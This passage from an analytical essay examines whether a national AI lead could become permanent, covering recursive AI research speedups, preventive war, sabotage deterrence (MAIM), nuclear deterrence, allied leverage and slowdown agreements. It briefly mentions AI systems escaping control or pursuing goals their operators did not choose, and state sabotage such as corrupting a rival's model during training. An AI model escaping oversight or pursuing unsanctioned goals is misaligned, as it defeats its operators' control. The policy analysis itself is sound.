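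But followers may not always gain from being far behind. Gilli and Gilli found that copying an advanced weapon takes equipment and experience that weaker states lack. A country with much worse AI might likewise be unable to use what it learned about the leader's AI. Catch-up could then be fastest when the gap is moderate and fail when it is very large, so the length of the leader's head start would matter far more than it does in Sytsma's model.

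Another assumption is that AGI can replace human labour completely. If people still had to do some of the work, extra AI would add less to output, as in the earlier example of nursing and child care. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that the feedback from deployment is weaker while human labour remains important, but that this does not rule out a decisive advantage.

The model also omits trade in goods and services, and its equations have no direct equivalent of Davidson's German factories, which would spread income and technology to the follower. It does not include AI systems that escape control or pursue goals their operators did not choose. The leader would be more exposed to such failures than the follower because it would be using more AI, and a serious failure could destroy its advantage.

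### How far AI speeds up AI research

Because nearly all the hundredfold gaps depend on a positive λx, the most important evidence concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this could make progress accelerate by itself, without more researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

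return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. With ability measured by Epoch AI's index, the third is about 6.5. Progress would accelerate by itself if the second quantity, the gain in AI research productivity from a one-point rise in the index, were at least 15 percent, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual gain at about 9 percent since the first coding agents appeared. The product of the three is about 0.6, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration, although they think the effect has been growing.

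This result is also relevant to λx. If λx is below 1, better AI does not help a leader enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. A follower with the same number of researchers and chips would then gradually close the gap in algorithms, even without copying anything.

The estimate is fragile, however. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms were becoming ten times as efficient each year, not three. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7. The present 9 percent would then exceed it. The answer depends on figures that are mostly available only to AI companies.

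Engineers' own estimates are also hard to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by the research group METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a multiple of about four for its staff using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that laboratories have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, and that they may need ever more automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

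Tests of research ability avoid some of these problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that most existing benchmarks cover software engineering and not the choice of which ideas to pursue. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code, so that models could not gain an advantage from better programming. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

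Sherburn's results support quite different views of the pace of progress. The best models have doubled their ability every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, when ability is measured by how little computing they need to reach a given score. The final quality of their work still doubles only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency matters a great deal to a laboratory short of chips for experiments, but final quality is probably the more relevant measure if the leader needs better ideas than its rivals have.

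In both cases the models had a problem to work on from the start. Anthropic used a different benchmark, TASTE, to test how well models choose projects. A model sees two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers in 60 percent of cases at its highest effort, where guessing would give 50 percent. Other researchers agree an estimated 77 percent of the time. The test has only 92 pairs and uses a model Anthropic has since replaced, but it suggests AI was much weaker at choosing research than at carrying it out.

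Research, like programming, can be held back by one weak part. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which AI helps improve only some of the algorithms a system needs. Once those are much better, the others limit further progress. AI research could therefore speed up briefly and then slow down again, giving the leader a temporary gain instead of a permanently positive λx.

AI might also become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. AI may improve fastest in coding and much of mathematics, because results there are easy to check. A country that led in those fields could have extraordinary software and still build houses and care for patients at about the same speed as its rivals. Sytsma's model has a single measure of technology for the whole economy, so it cannot represent this difference.

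Forecasters take a sharp acceleration in AI progress seriously but do not consider it likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked them whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They gave this an 18 percent chance if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

If AI research does not accelerate by itself, a lasting lead would depend more on Sytsma's hardware loop, and so on how much the leader invests. Sytsma equates μ with the share of a country's output spent on AI infrastructure. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend more than 2 percent of American output on buildings and equipment in 2026, which would correspond to a μ of about 0.02. If λx and λh are both −0.15, as in the stable gap scenario, β would have to be almost 1, the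 top of its range, for the gaps to grow. If the leader spent 5 percent of its output, a β of 0.3 would be enough. Because nobody has measured β, we can't yet tell whether spending on that scale would make an American lead permanent.

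## How rivals and allies would respond to a lead that did not fade

Davidson's and Sytsma's arguments leave out the use of force, but governments that expected a rival to outgrow them for good might well resort to it. Gilpin thought that when power shifts between states, they either adjust the international order to match or fight a war that changes it, and that throughout history they have mostly fought.

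### Who has a reason to strike first

In Gilpin's account, the leader is usually the side that fears the future, because its challenger is growing faster. It may therefore attack while it still has the military advantage. He calls preventive war the most attractive response to decline, because it removes the source of the problem, and he observes that statesmen who saw a choice between declining and fighting have generally fought. They fight to limit their losses but soon lose control of events. Sparta went to war in 431 BC to stop the rise of Athens. The war lasted 27 years and exhausted both cities, which made it easier for Macedonia to conquer Greece later.

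Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, stressed that Sparta may have acted on a false belief. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but the Spartans thought it was still growing, so for them the only question was when to fight. Gilpin also said that his theory does not predict which side will start a war.

A rising challenger normally has good reason to wait, because each year of peace improves its position. If an AI lead kept widening, the leader could safely wait, while the challenger's chance of stopping it would shrink every year. China, though it has been the rising power for decades, would be in the position of Sparta, which Thucydides says went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens.

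A simple condition shows when a challenger would gain by acting early:

q × (E − B) > C

A challenger has reason to attack the leader's AI programme if q(E − B) > C, where q is the chance that the attack restores the balance, E is the value to the challenger of rough equality, B is the value of second place, and C is what the challenger loses by acting, including from retaliation. Suppose equality is worth 100, permanent second place is worth 30, an attack has an even chance of working, and the losses from acting are 20. The expected gain is 35, which exceeds the losses, so the challenger attacks. If it expects to catch up in a few years anyway, second place might be worth 80. The expected gain is then only 10, so it waits. These numbers are invented, but they show why a challenger's belief that the lead is permanent could be more dangerous than the lead itself.

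The leader could try to prevent an attack by promising the challenger a share of the gains. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises often fail when power is shifting. Once the leader has become much stronger, nothing forces it to keep its word, and the challenger knows this in advance.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Expecting this should deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would come before the rival finished its project.

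A state might escalate from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's model during training, to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or other targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a stand-off under the threat of such attacks may be the default, and that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI is currently an easy target. Its data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

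A state that wants to stop a dangerous AI project must first notice it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although China's AI industry was already a priority for American intelligence. Spying to judge a project's danger also looks much like spying to steal it, so close monitoring could provoke a crisis.

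Even a good spy agency could raise many false alarms. Suppose that five out of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that the agency correctly classifies 90 percent of both the dangerous projects and the harmless ones. It would flag four or five dangerous projects, but also nine or ten harmless ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and each could lead to an attack on a data centre running ordinary business software.

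Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without human help, as an example of where to draw the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, objects that this is far too late, since an intelligence explosion might be over before a rival could respond. It also points out that automation advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The second objection has grown stronger since, because AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research and did not cross a line on any particular day. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently",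 and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime, while they would have a strong reason to build superintelligence.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects.

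Delaying the leader helps a close follower more than a distant one. In the earlier example of an economy that doubles every month, a lead of eight months makes the leader 256 times as large as the follower. If sabotage sets the leader back by six months, the ratio falls to four. A follower as close as China therefore might not need to destroy the leader's programme, provided the leader could not do the same damage in return. A six-month delay would make little difference to a country several years behind. This may be why Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

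Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from analysts at RAND. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that defies it loses no more than that, so the threat gives it no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. A rival could also threaten targets other than AI, but that threat would be harder to believe. Even a Chinese threat to hit a data centre in Texas with missiles would be hard to believe, because the strike would be an attack on a nuclear power. The threat of a cyberattack is much more believable, but the damage would be easier to repair.

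Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is another critique. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt either country could gain a decisive advantage while they are only months apart. If governments share this doubt, it would help explain why states had not already gone beyond export controls to threats and sabotage, a question MIRI raised in 2025. In the condition above, E − B is small as long as the follower expects to keep up. Sabotage becomes more attractive as that expectation fades, so states' behavior so far is weak evidence of how they would act if a lead began to widen.

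MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. These activities are easier to see and stop. But restricting them would delay the benefits of AI, and the leader would have to accept limits long before it had anything its rivals feared.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

A leading country with a far larger economy might still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to do anything important. North Korea's economy is a tiny fraction of America's, yet the United States attacked Iran in 2026 and not North Korea. Nuclear weapons are not the only explanation, since North Korea can also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, but they make a mistake far more dangerous.

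To remove this protection, AI would have to help the leader destroy nearly all of a rival's warheads before launch and intercept nearly all the rest. The number that get through is

N × (1 − f) × (1 − d)

where N is the number of warheads, f is the share destroyed before launch, and d is the share of the remainder that the defences stop. China has about 600 warheads, by recent estimates. If f and d are both 90 percent, six get through. If both are 97 percent, the average falls to about 0.5, but there is still a chance of roughly 40 percent that at least one reaches its target. The rival could also double its arsenal, which would double the number that get through.

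To reach such figures, the leader would have to find submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land, or disable the communications that carry launch orders. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might be able to do this, partly because it could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Current systems are far from able to do it. Even Golden Dome, as planned, could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. The leader would also have to trust a system it could never test against a real nuclear attack.

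Rivals might respond to a technical breakthrough before they knew whether it worked. Gilpin noted in 1988 that each superpower feared such a breakthrough by the other, and cited the anxiety about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. He thought a state might start a war because it expected to grow weaker, even in a world with nuclear weapons. A state that feared for its deterrent could instead build more warheads or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, which would make an accidental war more likely.

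Nuclear deterrence already gives a leading state some of the security that people hope to get from AI. Wohlforth's *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014) re-examined Gilpin's theory in light of nuclear deterrence. According to a review by Monteiro, Wohlforth thought it exceedingly unlikely that an all-out war among the strongest states would reorganise the international system again. A rising state might therefore become strong enough to change the system but never get the opportunity that war gave past challengers.

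Wohlforth also questioned whether leadership causes decline. He found no evidence that the costs of leadership slow a hegemon's growth more than other states' growth, or that free-riding gets worse as those costs rise, and he argued that a hegemon can act to slow the spread of its techniques. According to Ikenberry's summary, newer research shows that hegemons can use their position to slow their decline and soften its effects. This supports the idea that AI could delay decline, since the leader already has some means of doing so. But one of Wohlforth's main reasons for optimism about avoiding war is that he expects nuclear deterrence to last, and an AI lead large enough to end deterrence would remove that reason.

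Nuclear deterrence protects a country from conquest but not from falling behind. If the leader outgrew everyone peacefully, as Davidson imagines, a nuclear-armed rival could keep its territory and government while losing its markets and its influence over other countries. The rival could threaten nuclear war to prevent this, but few would believe the threat.

### Whether other states would combine against the leader

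Realist theories of international relations predict that states will balance against a dominant power by arming themselves or forming alliances. After the Cold War, states mostly did not do this against the United States. *Unrest Assured* quotes Wohlforth's explanation from 1999 that the American advantage was so large that no state could match it "for many decades". It disputes his view that such a world would be peaceful, arguing that a single superpower may still fight smaller states that resist it. Craig, in *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution*, summarises a later version of Wohlforth's argument, in which geography and the structure of the international system discourage rivals, rather than affection for the United States or fear of it. Craig thinks nuclear weapons strengthen this explanation, because a country that can deter an invasion by itself has less need to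 match the leader's army.

An AI monopoly might change this calculation even for allies. Kritik Bakis expects that many countries would feel uneasy if only one state had superintelligence, and would doubt that the United States would use it for anyone's benefit but its own. The United States could reassure its allies by giving them secure access, much as it extended military protection after 1945. But Gilpin cites Rome as a warning, because it taught the Goths its military techniques in return for help on the frontier and later had to fight Goths who used them. He also cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that each new member of a coalition leaves less for the others, so large coalitions tend to lose members.

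Europe wants its own AI capacity. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Union plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, which is less than a fifth of what Amazon alone intends to invest this year. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said technological sovereignty more broadly would take at least €500 billion. According to EUbusiness, the EU's envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. Reaching that target would make Europe less dependent on the United States without making it a rival at the frontier.

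Smaller states can do more by controlling something the leader needs. ASML's chipmaking machines give the Netherlands this kind of power, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI chips. But allies also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China after American pressure. Allies would probably use their supplies to bargain for access and a share of the profits, and would cut them off only if they came to fear the United States more than they needed it.

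China has already used its control of minerals to weaken American restrictions on technology. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on products containing them, with special reviews for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

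This kind of leverage lasts only until the leader finds a substitute. If the leader has six months' stock of a mineral and needs three years to build its own refineries, a cutoff would leave it short for two and a half years. If AI and robots halved the building time, the shortage would last one year. A supplier that expects its leverage to shrink has a reason to use it soon, just as a challenger that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack soon.

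Energy gives other countries a different kind of leverage. The International Energy Agency said in November 2026 that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment were limiting the growth of data centres. Kritik Bakis notes that some American labs would like to build abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large campus for American AI companies. A host government can demand chips or access to models in return, and in a crisis it could cut the power. The United States might also have to defend such sites, and its war with Iran showed that this can be very expensive in the Gulf.

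### What resistance would cost the leader

All these responses would add to the leader's protection costs, which an AI lead was supposed to reduce. In the earlier example, the leader has to outspend its challenger by half. The table shows what happens in that example if AI doubles the leader's economy relative to the challenger's and other states react.

| Situation | Leader's military burden |
|---|---|
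| Before the AI lead | 3.0% of output |
| AI doubles the leader's relative size, and nobody reacts | 1.5% |
| The challenger doubles its arms spending to 8 percent of output | 3.0% |
| An equally large state also joins the challenger and spends 4 percent | 4.5% |
| The leader is 100 times the challenger's size, and the challenger alone spends 25 percent | 0.4% |

If a moderate lead frightens the challenger into doubling its military budget, the leader saves nothing, and if it also creates a hostile alliance, the leader has to spend more than before. With an enormous lead, the leader could afford ordinary arms races again. But it would first have to pass through a moderate lead, when its rivals could still hope to stop it.

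The table also leaves out the cost of guarding the AI. If protection against sabotage added 10 percent to the $740 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026, it would cost $74 billion a year, about 8 percent of American military spending in 2025. Companies would pay some of this, which would leave them less to spend on research. They would need some of the same security anyway to prevent the theft of models, so not all of the $74 billion would be an extra cost of rivalry.

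### Agreements to slow down

The leader could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits with its main rival. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must take part in any military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

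None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI, but an incident channel could prevent a war if one government mistook an accident at a data centre for sabotage. Limits on development would need inspections, which take a long time to negotiate. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years before agreeing, in November 2026, to start drafting rules for them.

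In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

A leader can slow down alone to work on safety until its lead runs out, but a lasting slowdown needs its rivals to join. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead, produce two much stronger models a year and wait three months after each, about the longest delay in Amodei's plan. Their lead would disappear after about 16 months if Chinese labs never waited, but would stay the same if Chinese labs did likewise.

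Kritik Bakis thinks the United States could hold back most comfortably if rivals found it hard to catch up and China was not racing for the frontier. If China were racing, a joint agreement would be more useful but fragile, because each side could gain by secretly breaking it. The essay predicts that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first, so the more comfortable situation might not last long. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage would push both sides towards inspections, since neither would accept a halt it could not check. MIRI considers this argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

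The leader might also give up part of its lead permanently. In the earlier condition, a challenger stops gaining from an attack once the value of second place rises from 30 to more than 60. Sharing medical discoveries, computing power or seats on a body that oversees the most powerful models could raise that value. Gilpin regretted that the Munich agreement of 1938 had given appeasement such a bad name. Britain's concessions to the United States before 1914 ended a century of hostility and won it an ally in two world wars. But Britain was conceding to a country that was overtaking it, and a leader that was pulling away would feel much less pressure to do the same.

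Rivals would also want an assurance that is harder to withdraw than a promise. Under MAIM, states would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could read as a serious escalation, so each side would deliberately leave its projects open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. The United States withdrew in 2002, when its old rival had become far weaker.
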